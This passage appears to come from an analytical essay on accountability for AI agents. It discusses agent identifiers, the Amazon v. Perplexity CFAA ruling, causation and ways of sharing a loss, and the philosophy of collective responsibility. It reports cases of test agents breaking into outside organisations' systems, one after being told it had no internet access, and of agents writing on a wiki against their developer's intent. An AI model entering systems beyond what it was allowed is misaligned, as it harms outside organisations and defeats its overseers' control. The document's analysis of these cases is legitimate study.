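An agent identifier could have let Shambaugh contact the owner, or a company able to suspend the agent, on the first day. But the owner ran the software themselves and used several companies' models, so no single provider would naturally have issued the identifier. GitHub would have had to require one. A signature made with the owner's own key would have proved little more than the account already did.

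Delegation might have helped the owner's defence. The owner had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so a credential recording permission to publish posts would have covered the attack without showing whether the owner had asked for it. The Chinese scheme would have given a court the owner's name but would not have changed Shambaugh's figures of 75, 20 and 5 per cent. To revise them, he would have needed a record of the owner's instructions and of every change to the soul file.

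The German wiki is a much better case for signed requests. If OpenAI had signed its test agents' traffic, anyone checking Leitner's server logs could have identified the company in May, rather than the public having to wait until September. This would have worked whatever the agents called themselves, provided that OpenAI's systems added the signature after each request left the agent. An agent that attaches its own identifier may be able to leave it off, and these agents were already using the wiki in ways OpenAI had not intended.

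A delegation credential could also have shown that the agents were allowed to read websites but not write on them, so a wiki that checked it could have rejected the first post. The Chinese scheme would have been less useful to Leitner than a plain signature, because he would have had to go through a legal authority to learn the company's name. A large company testing its own products has a weaker claim to that anonymity than a person whose agent writes to a newspaper.

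### Anonymous protest and accountability in reserve

The main objection to these schemes is that they could end anonymous protest. A person who criticises an employer or a government may have done nothing wrong and still lose a great deal if somebody links their agent to them. If owners expect to be identified, their participation thresholds will rise. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chan and colleagues had already described the privacy risks of making agents identifiable.

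He and colleagues reply that a scheme can link an agent to a person without ordinarily revealing who that person is. Websites would see an anonymous but verified agent, and only a proper legal process could unmask the owner after serious harm. They argue that watching an agent or giving it a bad reputation does not compensate a victim, and that safeguards will sometimes fail, so the law needs some way to reach a specific person.

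This is a good answer when the main danger comes from companies that collect data or strangers who might harass the owner, but a much weaker one when people are protesting against the government that can open both halves of the register. He and colleagues accept that protection then depends entirely on the country's rule of law, and they leave open whether China meets that condition. In a country with independent courts, the same design could protect protesters fairly well.

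Mass action creates another difficulty, even with good courts. Suppose 5,000 agents file complaints on a ministry's website and it goes offline for a morning. If a judge considers the total damage, police might be allowed to unmask all 5,000 owners, including those whose agents filed one polite complaint. If the judge considers each owner's share, no one did enough to justify being unmasked. A fair rule could require evidence that a particular agent did something unlawful before anyone learned its owner's name. That would protect most of the owners while still allowing police to identify someone who had told an agent to flood the site.

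Sometimes nobody needs to know who owns an agent. An air district that receives 20,000 comments wants to know whether they come from 20,000 residents. Cryptographers have developed anonymous credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves without giving their name. A credential that proved residence and worked only once per proposal would expose an organiser who had invented commenters, without identifying the residents. Somebody would still have to issue the credentials fairly, and residents without documents might again be at a disadvantage.

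### Agents outside every scheme

An owner can run an open model on a home computer, where no company can sign its requests or demand a name. Shambaugh pointed out that such models are already common and that the large labs' safeguards do not cover them. A national scheme also has little power over agents run from abroad. The Chinese scheme lets services accept calls without proof where accountability is not required. An agent that works through its owner's logged-in browser may look like the owner.

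Registered agents can mislead investigators too. Someone may steal a key, or take over an agent whose owner has done everything correctly. An owner may also pay someone else to register the agent. He and colleagues concede that their scheme would then identify a specific person, but not the one responsible.

Websites could refuse every agent without an identifier, but they would first have to tell agents from people. A strict site might turn away human visitors who use privacy tools and still let a clever unregistered agent through. A milder rule would let unidentified visitors read and post a little, and reserve bulk access for agents that somebody vouches for. Large services can enforce such a rule, but DseWiki had seen about two edits a year, and nobody was watching for agents when they arrived.

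## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is it when an agent visits a site?

Amazon is one of the few websites with the resources to turn agents away, and it has asked American courts to help. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed authorised access. Anyone who loses at least $5,000 in a year because of such an offence can also sue the offender.

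### The shopper Amazon had refused

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for, say, a kettle from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

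Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, but Perplexity carried on. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do that. Amazon sued in November 2025.

*Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that Amazon said it was protecting customers' accounts, while Perplexity argued that Amazon feared losing an audience for its ads. Both motives are plausible. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' websites.

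On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her reasoning followed a 2016 case in which Power Ventures, a social media company, had used Facebook members' accounts to send messages after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that Power Ventures needed permission from both the members and Facebook. Chesney also accepted that Amazon had lost well over $5,000, partly through staff time spent on tools to block Comet. Other judges suspended the injunction during the appeal.

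### What the appeals court decided

Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

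The court did not need to answer that question. Judge Smith's (2026) opinion of 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* starts from the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one that accessed Amazon.

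The court then asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, access means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

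Smith added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have turned ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime. The 2016 Facebook case did not settle who counts as accessing a site, because the judges there had argued about permission and assumed that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason as its federal claim. The state law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

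The court limited its decision to this software and the evidence before it. It lifted the injunction because it found Amazon unlikely to win, but this was not a final judgment. It did not decide whether Amazon's refusal had made the access unauthorised, whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as entering the site. In a footnote, it noted that Amazon could still set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

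On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and its earlier ruling stands while the lawsuit continues.

### Where the software runs, or whose errand it is

Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents, including potentially destructive ones, may enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The argument is serious because Amazon owns the servers and had clearly refused access, and a site can hardly manage its visitors if agents pass for people. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, agrees that site owners need this power to fend off attacks but expects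 them to claim too much of it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, said the ruling was correct both legally and technically. It says large companies too often use the Act to bully newcomers that make useful tools, and that even developers whose tools only help other people reach websites worry about prosecution.

The law professor Orin Kerr had proposed a different approach before the ruling. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, he recalls giving an assistant the password to an email account to collect his students' assignments. She was legally in his place while she did that, but would have been in the same position as a thief if she had used the password for her own ends. Kerr also questions whether a shopping account, which often exists mainly to track customers, marks off a private space the way a private message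 does.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, applies much the same idea to agents. Wu accepts the result in Perplexity's case but thinks the court relied too heavily on where the software runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer instead of the user's machine. If a user asked both Perplexity's agent and OpenAI's to buy the same kettle, only OpenAI might face a claim that it had entered Amazon's system. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. The developer would share the user's right to enter unless it used the visit for its own purposes.

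This is a better test for shopping, because where the software runs doesn't affect what the user wanted or what Amazon lost. It would be harder to apply to protest, because "help the campaign" is less specific than an order for a kettle and could cover a polite letter or an attack.

### When nobody asked for the break-in

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It multiplied far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove Morris meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them.

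Many copies of the 1988 Morris worm arrived from other people's computers. If responsibility depended only on whose machine contacted the target, those people would have been the intruders, although they had asked for nothing and were victims themselves. Holding Morris responsible makes sense if a tool acts for whoever sets it to work. In Amazon's case, that was the shopper.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, so the company was both their developer and their user. Soon after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that two of the organisations had not noticed, and that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of them connected.

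The obstacle to a prosecution is intent. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Nobody at either company is known to have asked for these break-ins. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

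The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession. But that substitution matters a great deal legally, because a company can be guilty when an employee intended the crime while working for it. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, it has no intent that the law could attribute to the company.

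Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that after several incidents, another would be "knowing". This is a strong argument that later tests were careless, but it's weaker as proof of a crime, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers.

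Cohen and colleagues suggest a charge based on recklessness, since the Act covers people who enter a computer and recklessly cause damage. They argue that running a capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could qualify. But recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the entry was intentional, as it was in Morris's case. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack test programs, not other people's computers.

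Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". If that term included people who run a personal agent at home, the bill would apply to many individuals as well as the big laboratories.

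Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies to ordinary owners as well as developers. The law group that sued OpenAI in September relies on it (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), but the group must still prove its claim under the state's hacking law, which requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly".

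### Ten thousand users and one site

Suppose 10,000 people read a call to protest against a bank, and each sends an agent to the bank's website. If the agents work like the Assistant, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests 10,000 separate acts by users, each with its own intent. One user may have asked the agent to file a complaint, another to take the site offline, and a third to "help".

Users who wanted to complain have probably committed no offence. In an earlier case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access without authorisation, and customers may normally enter their own accounts. If the site crashes, prosecutors would probably use a part of the Act that punishes sending code or commands in order to cause damage. That part applies regardless of who "accessed" the bank, so the Perplexity ruling would not settle the case.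 The user who ordered the attack could be guilty, but the one who asked for a complaint did not intend to cause damage. The user who said "help" would be in a much weaker position if they learned what the agent was doing and left it running.

The bank might post a notice forbidding AI agents, and an agent could read it without its owner seeing it. The law usually treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the person who employs them. If an AI agent is only a tool, it is hard to see how its reading the notice could give the owner that knowledge.

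The bank would also struggle to sue users one by one. If the crowd cost it $50,000, the average user's share would be $5. That share would reach the Act's $5,000 minimum only if the total loss were $50 million. The rules of conspiracy and joint liability would determine whether the bank could add the shares together.

Terms of service give the bank a more practical option. It could close all 10,000 accounts without going to court, and users might lose theirs over a tool they barely understood. A contract claim can also succeed where a hacking claim fails. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ later agreed to a judgment including $500,000 in damages, after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

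Developers have the most to gain from the ruling, as long as their agents work through users' own machines. OpenClaw often works roughly this way, even when it queries a model elsewhere. If a company ran all 10,000 agents on its own servers, the bank could try to treat that company as the visitor, even though the users had given the same instructions. If a developer changed its software to send every agent to the bank without any owner asking, the developer would look much more like Morris than like Perplexity.

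The person who wrote the call to act has not accessed anything. American law protects most political appeals, including many that approve of breaking the law, unless the speaker is trying to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That protection suits an appeal to people because they can decide for themselves whether to act. But someone who wrote instructions that made agents attack the bank without their owners' knowledge would be using other people's tools, and a court could reasonably treat the attack as the writer's own.

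### Outside the United States

Other countries do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of "whoever", and some place more weight on recklessness. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as amended, covers people who commit an act they know is unauthorised and are reckless about whether it will impair a computer. British users who sent agents to a site they knew was failing, after its owner had told them to stop, could face more legal risk than American users. But the London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system.

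EU countries must make it a crime to seriously disrupt a computer system intentionally and without right, at least in cases that are not minor. They can therefore decide whether to prosecute someone whose agent added one ten-thousandth of the traffic. Whoever wrote the call to action may face a greater risk there than in the United States. The organiser in the Lufthansa case avoided conviction only because the demonstration itself was not a crime.

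## Dividing responsibility for a harm that nobody led

Amazon could at least show that it had told Perplexity to stay away. But a campaign through agents may do harm even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a city permit office can process 1,000 forms a day and its computer system fails if more arrive. A post urges residents to object to a new parking charge, and 5,000 of them each have an agent file one lawful form on the same morning. The system fails for days, and businesses waiting for permits lose a total of $100,000.

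Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's act. If any one resident had not taken part, 4,999 forms would still have arrived and the system would still have failed. Under this test, therefore, none of the 5,000 residents caused the loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any 1,001 of these forms would have been just enough to crash the system, so each form belongs to a set that would have been insufficient without it, and every resident counts as a cause. The test doesn't settle how much, if anything, each resident should pay.

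### Three ways to share $100,000

Equal shares come to $20 each. The Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives the same figure. Imagine that the residents file one at a time in a random order, and charge each of them for whatever loss their form adds. The first 1,000 forms add nothing, the next adds the whole $100,000, and the rest add nothing. Each resident has a one in 5,000 chance of being the 1,001st, so the average charge is

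$100,000 × 1/5,000 = $20.

Any rule that divides the whole loss and treats identical contributors alike must give this answer. When contributions differ, the rules give different answers. If one resident's agent files 2,000 forms and 3,000 other residents file one each, the heavy filer would owe $40,000 under a charge per form. Under the Shapley value, that person would owe about $33,400 and each of the others about $22.

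The "but for" test can also charge residents more in total than the loss they caused. Suppose the office merely slows down, and every form beyond the first 1,000 costs the waiting businesses $25. The loss is again $100,000, but removing any one form would save $25. If all 5,000 residents paid that amount, the businesses would receive $125,000. The Shapley value is still $20 per resident.

A second approach makes whoever is caught liable for the whole harm. If one of 5,000 residents is caught, and all are equally likely to be that person, each pays $20 on average. But the person caught pays $100,000, the kind of result that made Eric Rosol's sentence look so harsh. That person might have a right to recover $20 from each of the others, but would have to find and sue them.

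A third approach is to charge only the people who wanted the office to fail. If there were 50 of them, they could split the whole loss, although the other 4,950 forms would have crashed the system without theirs. If they paid only their own shares, the businesses would bear $99,000.

| Rule | Who pays | What the businesses can recover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5,000 people, $20 each | $100,000 | Finding and suing people costs more than they owe |
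| Full liability for whoever is caught | One person, $100,000 | Whatever that person has | Chance decides who pays |
| Whole loss on those who intended it | 50 people, $2,000 each | $100,000 | Proving intent; the harm did not depend on them |
| Own shares from those who intended it | 50 people, $20 each | $1,000 | The businesses bear nearly everything |

Somebody has to decide who did anything wrong before the loss is divided. Splitting it equally would make thousands of people pay for exercising a right, even though equal shares look fairest arithmetically.

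### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to examine what each person had caused and chosen, and rejected the usual answers of blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that it helps to describe the failure more precisely. There may be no one who caused an entire oil spill, but investigators can often find out who neglected a safety precaution. At the permit office, replacing "the system failed" with "the software sent every form at nine o'clock" narrows the group who might be responsible from 5,000 people to far fewer.

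Thompson accepts that the harm may still exceed everything that individuals did wrong. To make clear whom to blame next time, Thompson proposes appointing overseers who must look for structural weaknesses. A leaderless campaign has nobody to appoint an overseer, though the city could appoint one for its own office.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996 and named three further barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four. The three she added are dismissing errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and relying on terms of service that let a company own software without answering for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Here, a resident might blame the agent, and the developer might call the timing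 a bug and point to its terms.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The permit office case looks like a void if you consider only the residents, but more like fragmented responsibility if the post's author chose the day, the developer chose the hour and the city bought a system that could not handle the load.

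### Whether an act that makes no difference can be wrong

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong even if nobody notices its effects. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference made by one press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit thought the torturers were clearly acting wrongly and offered two possible explanations. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which is a lot in total. The other is that each knowingly joins a group that together causes great suffering.

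Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such effects but called Parfit's main arguments "highly questionable". One of these was that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice, so imperceptible harms must exist.

Parfit's first explanation works for the office that slows down. If 500 businesses are waiting, each form costs each business five cents, which none would notice, but the total is $25. The explanation does not work for the office that crashes, because one fewer form would have saved the businesses nothing.

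For such harms, Parfit had relied on what the group did together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft paper, he withdrew this argument and wrote that "the mistake was mine". People should consider the likely effects of their own acts, given what they have reason to believe. If a resident thinks the number of other filers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, there is a one in 10,000 chance that the resident's form will be the one that crashes the system, so the expected harm is $10. Filing is reasonable if the objection is worth more than that.

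An awkward consequence of this approach is that residents have less reason to hold back as the failure becomes more certain. A resident who is certain that 4,999 others will file can expect to do no harm, even if that resident hopes the office will fail.

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) avoids this by holding people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, regardless of how much they contribute. One of Kutz's examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference. On Kutz's view, a resident who tells an agent to "help jam the office" shares responsibility for the jam, while one who only wants to oppose the parking charge does not.

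This fits most people's sense that the 50 residents who wanted a failure behaved worse than the rest. One objection is that it holds people accountable for enormous harms to which they contributed almost nothing. Kutz replies that accountability does not always justify punishment, and that a participant may instead owe an apology or help with repairs. Personal agents raise a harder problem, because an owner may not know what the agent has joined.

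### Blaming a group that never formed

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a collection of strangers can be responsible for "failing to transform itself into an organized group" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005). In her examples, bystanders watch an attack that none of them could have stopped alone but several could have stopped together. Stanley Bates replied that people who face the same emergency and can talk to each other are not really a random collection.

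Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, sets a stricter condition: the members of a blameworthy group must see themselves as part of something that can act together. Suppose somebody dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. It would be unjust to blame just any two people who did not lift it, and most of us would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. Petersson would also require them to have seen themselves as part of a group that could lift it together.

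Residents who have never heard of each other do not meet this test. Agents could strengthen Held's argument, because they might need only seconds to learn that 5,000 forms were coming and schedule them over five days. But if only the agents knew the forms were coming, their owners did not knowingly neglect the problem.

Torbjörn Tännsjö would allow a group to be punished simply because it caused harm. He compares this to strict liability, under which people pay for damage even if they were not at fault. Petersson objects that strict liability is nearly always about compensation and prevention, and does not imply guilt. This distinction is useful for the permit office, because the city could add a small charge to every form to pay for failures without accusing anybody of causing one.

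### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe a different problem. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, the manufacturer of a machine that behaves in unforeseeable ways lacks the control that responsibility normally requires. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

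In the permit office case, every agent did what its owner asked, so it is not an example of this. It would be closer to one if an owner had told an agent to "oppose the charge" and the agent had decided to file 2,000 forms.

Several philosophers think the gap is smaller than Matthias suggested, or not a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises their positions. Peter Königs argues that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard emphasises responsibility for correcting the problem. Trystan Goetze proposes that people can be responsible on behalf of a machine with which they are "morally entangled". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the gap into four, which makes it easier to see what is missing. For example, nobody may be culpable, while the developer still owes the public an explanation and has a duty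 to prevent a repeat.

These replies are convincing about explanation and repair, but less so about punishment. John Danaher calls the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a "retribution gap". Closing it by punishing an innocent owner would be unjust.

### Where the legal tools fail

American law can make one person answer for what others did, but most of the rules that do this require an agreement or a wrongful act. Even before that, the businesses' claims might fail because American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

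A conspiracy is an agreement to do something unlawful, and its members can be liable for what the others do to carry it out. The agreement may be unspoken, but people who respond separately to the same post have not necessarily agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a competition case, the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough to show an agreement. This matters for agents because copies of one model often make the same choice without communicating.

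Under joint and several liability, any one defendant can be held liable for the whole harm. This rule can apply to people who had no agreement with each other if their wrongful acts cause one indivisible harm. But a resident who filed one lawful form has done nothing wrongful. Many states also limit the rule, so that defendants with a small share of the fault pay only that share.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 California Supreme Court decision. Women who said they had developed tumours because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. At the permit office, the records may show exactly who filed. If so, the businesses would not need this rule. It might suit a claim against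 developers if several companies' agents shared the same fault, but courts have rarely extended it beyond DES.

To win a claim for aiding, a plaintiff must show that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant gave more than routine help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting and recommending the group's content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group's posts much like anyone else's.

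*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is the closest of these cases to the permit office. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began to boycott white merchants to demand racial equality. Most of the boycott was peaceful, but some supporters used threats or violence. A state court held the participants jointly liable for everything the merchants had lost over seven years, about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment, holding that the merchants could recover losses caused by violence or threats but not those caused by the peaceful boycott. A person could be liable for belonging to a group in which others had been violent only if the group itself had unlawful aims and the person intended to further them.

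This would protect most of the 5,000 residents, who also have a constitutional right to petition the government. The 50 who wanted the office to fail have less protection, because courts have held that this right doesn't cover people who use an official procedure only to cause harm.

Later litigation has made the liability of protest organisers less certain. In July 2016 DeRay Mckesson took part in a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, over the police killing of Alton Sterling. An unidentified person threw a hard object that seriously injured a police officer. The officer sued Mckesson, arguing that he had negligently led protesters onto a highway where a violent confrontation was foreseeable.

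A federal appeals court allowed this claim in 2019. In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the Supreme Court set that decision aside so that Louisiana's highest court could decide whether state law recognised such a duty. The Louisiana court held that it did, and the appeals court allowed the claim again in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in April 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the Court had recently rejected negligence as a standard for punishing speech. If negligence were enough, anyone who called for a lawful protest would have to worry about what strangers might do there.

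### The "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than the philosophers they summarise and try to prove that full accountability is sometimes impossible. Their theorem, published in April 2026, concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence each other. It looks for a way to divide responsibility that meets four conditions:

- Attributability: people or agents can have a share only if their acts changed the probability of the outcome.
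- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies when influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and one agent. For example, a doctor may correct a diagnostic program, whose next recommendation influences the doctor. An agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions, which measure how much of its behaviour falls outside human approval and how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the agents in such loops, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop.

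Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in that loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

This limit is called the Accountability Horizon. In a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so nobody holds the remaining tenth of the responsibility. More audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

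The proof assumes that the pattern of influence stays fixed and that feedback settles into a single stable result. Results from 3,000 simulated groups matched the theorem, but Tibebu and Shemtaga say the tests show only that the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

It does not describe the permit office well. The residents instructed their agents, the agents filed the forms, and no information came back in time to change anyone's decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility in one-way systems like this can always be divided, however autonomous the agents are.

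Yet the paper's conditions fail here. Once 5,000 forms are certain to arrive, no single form changes the probability of failure, so Attributability gives everyone a share of zero and the shares cannot add up to 1. This has nothing to do with AI, since the same would be true if 5,000 people had brought paper forms. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that anyone who can foresee an outcome also affects it. It also cites Wright's test in support of Attributability, but the paper's formula compares the outcome with and without one act, much as the "but for" test does.

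If turnout were uncertain, each form would have a small effect and equal shares might satisfy Attributability. But a share of 1/5,000 would still fail Non-vacuity if the minimum share were above 0.0002. Tibebu and Shemtaga call a system that gives everyone negligible responsibility governance "in name only". Their criticism is reasonable for blame but not for compensation, because 5,000 payments of $20 would cover the whole loss.

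The Foreseeability condition is also doubtful. If someone fires into a crowd with a 30 per cent chance of hitting anyone, and kills a person, few people would say the shooter is only 30 per cent responsible.

Loops would appear if agents reported the turnout to their owners and the owners changed their instructions. Even then, the theorem would show only that some outcome of the smallest loop lacked a full set of responsible parties. That outcome need not be the office's failure, which depends on thousands of people outside that loop.

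Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead, and mention joint and several liability as a precedent. They accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on individual shares alone.

### Owner, author, developer or host

Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for the harm falls on the agent's owner, on the person who triggered its behaviour or on the organisation that deployed it. In the permit office case, the best guide to responsibility is who knew about the surge and who could have prevented it.

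**Owners.** As in the bank protest, owners should answer for ordering the failure or knowingly letting it continue, but should owe nothing for filing one lawful form. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that running agents under negligent policies could also shift blame to owners. For example, an owner might let an agent file any number of forms and never check.

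Courts would also need to know how many owners there were. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that accountability depends on working out which AI did what. If each owner secretly ran 200 agents, the 5,000 forms would come from only 25 people, and each equal share would rise to $4,000.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship if its owner does not appear. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds. This could work for an agent that earns its own money, but an agent that files one form may have no money to seize. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents to corporations, but these 5,000 agents have no shared bank account to pay damages from.

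The surge would not have happened without the post calling for it, so the person who wrote the post passes the "but for" test that the residents fail. That cannot be enough for liability, because anyone who starts a successful petition passes it too. A writer who knew the office's limit and chose one morning in order to exceed it could fairly pay the whole loss, even if everyone who responded acted lawfully, while one who simply gave a deadline should pay nothing. For cases in between, recklessness is a better standard than negligence, because it lets people call for a protest without having to predict how every stranger will respond.

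**The developer.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If one company's software sent all 5,000 forms at nine o'clock, that company could have prevented the failure with one change, while each resident would have had to find out about thousands of others. The argument is weaker if ten developers each supplied 500 agents, because none would have seen enough traffic to crash the office. It is also weak against volunteers who publish free software and cannot see what its users do.

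European law would leave gaps too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide models and AI systems, but firms that make the tools agents use may provide neither. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses like those of the businesses.

**The host.** After *Taamneh*, a forum that treats the call like any other post is unlikely to be liable for aiding, and American law generally protects websites from claims over what their users write. A host that writes the instructions itself is in a different position. If the instructions that agents download from a forum like Moltbook included filing at nine o'clock, the forum would have written the call, and the agents' owners might never have seen it.

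The city may also bear some responsibility. It invited objections, knew how many forms its system could take, and could have extended the businesses' deadlines once the system failed. Public bodies often have legal immunity from such claims, so the businesses might not be able to force it to pay. But if nobody intended the failure, the city has a better reason to cover the loss than any resident who sent one form.

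## Safeguards in agents and around them

If the 5,000 forms had arrived over six days instead of in one morning, the permit office would not have failed and nobody would have had to answer for it. The agents, their developers or the office itself could have spaced them out. An agent reads the call to action and has its owner's instructions, a developer can notice thousands of accounts requesting the same thing, and a website can count incoming requests. But a check at any of these points will also hinder some lawful campaigns, because their requests can look just like an attacker's.

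### Taking orders only from the owner

An agent that obeys only its owner treats everything else it reads as information. If a forum post says "file your objection at nine on Monday", the agent may tell its owner about the post but has no duty to follow the instruction.

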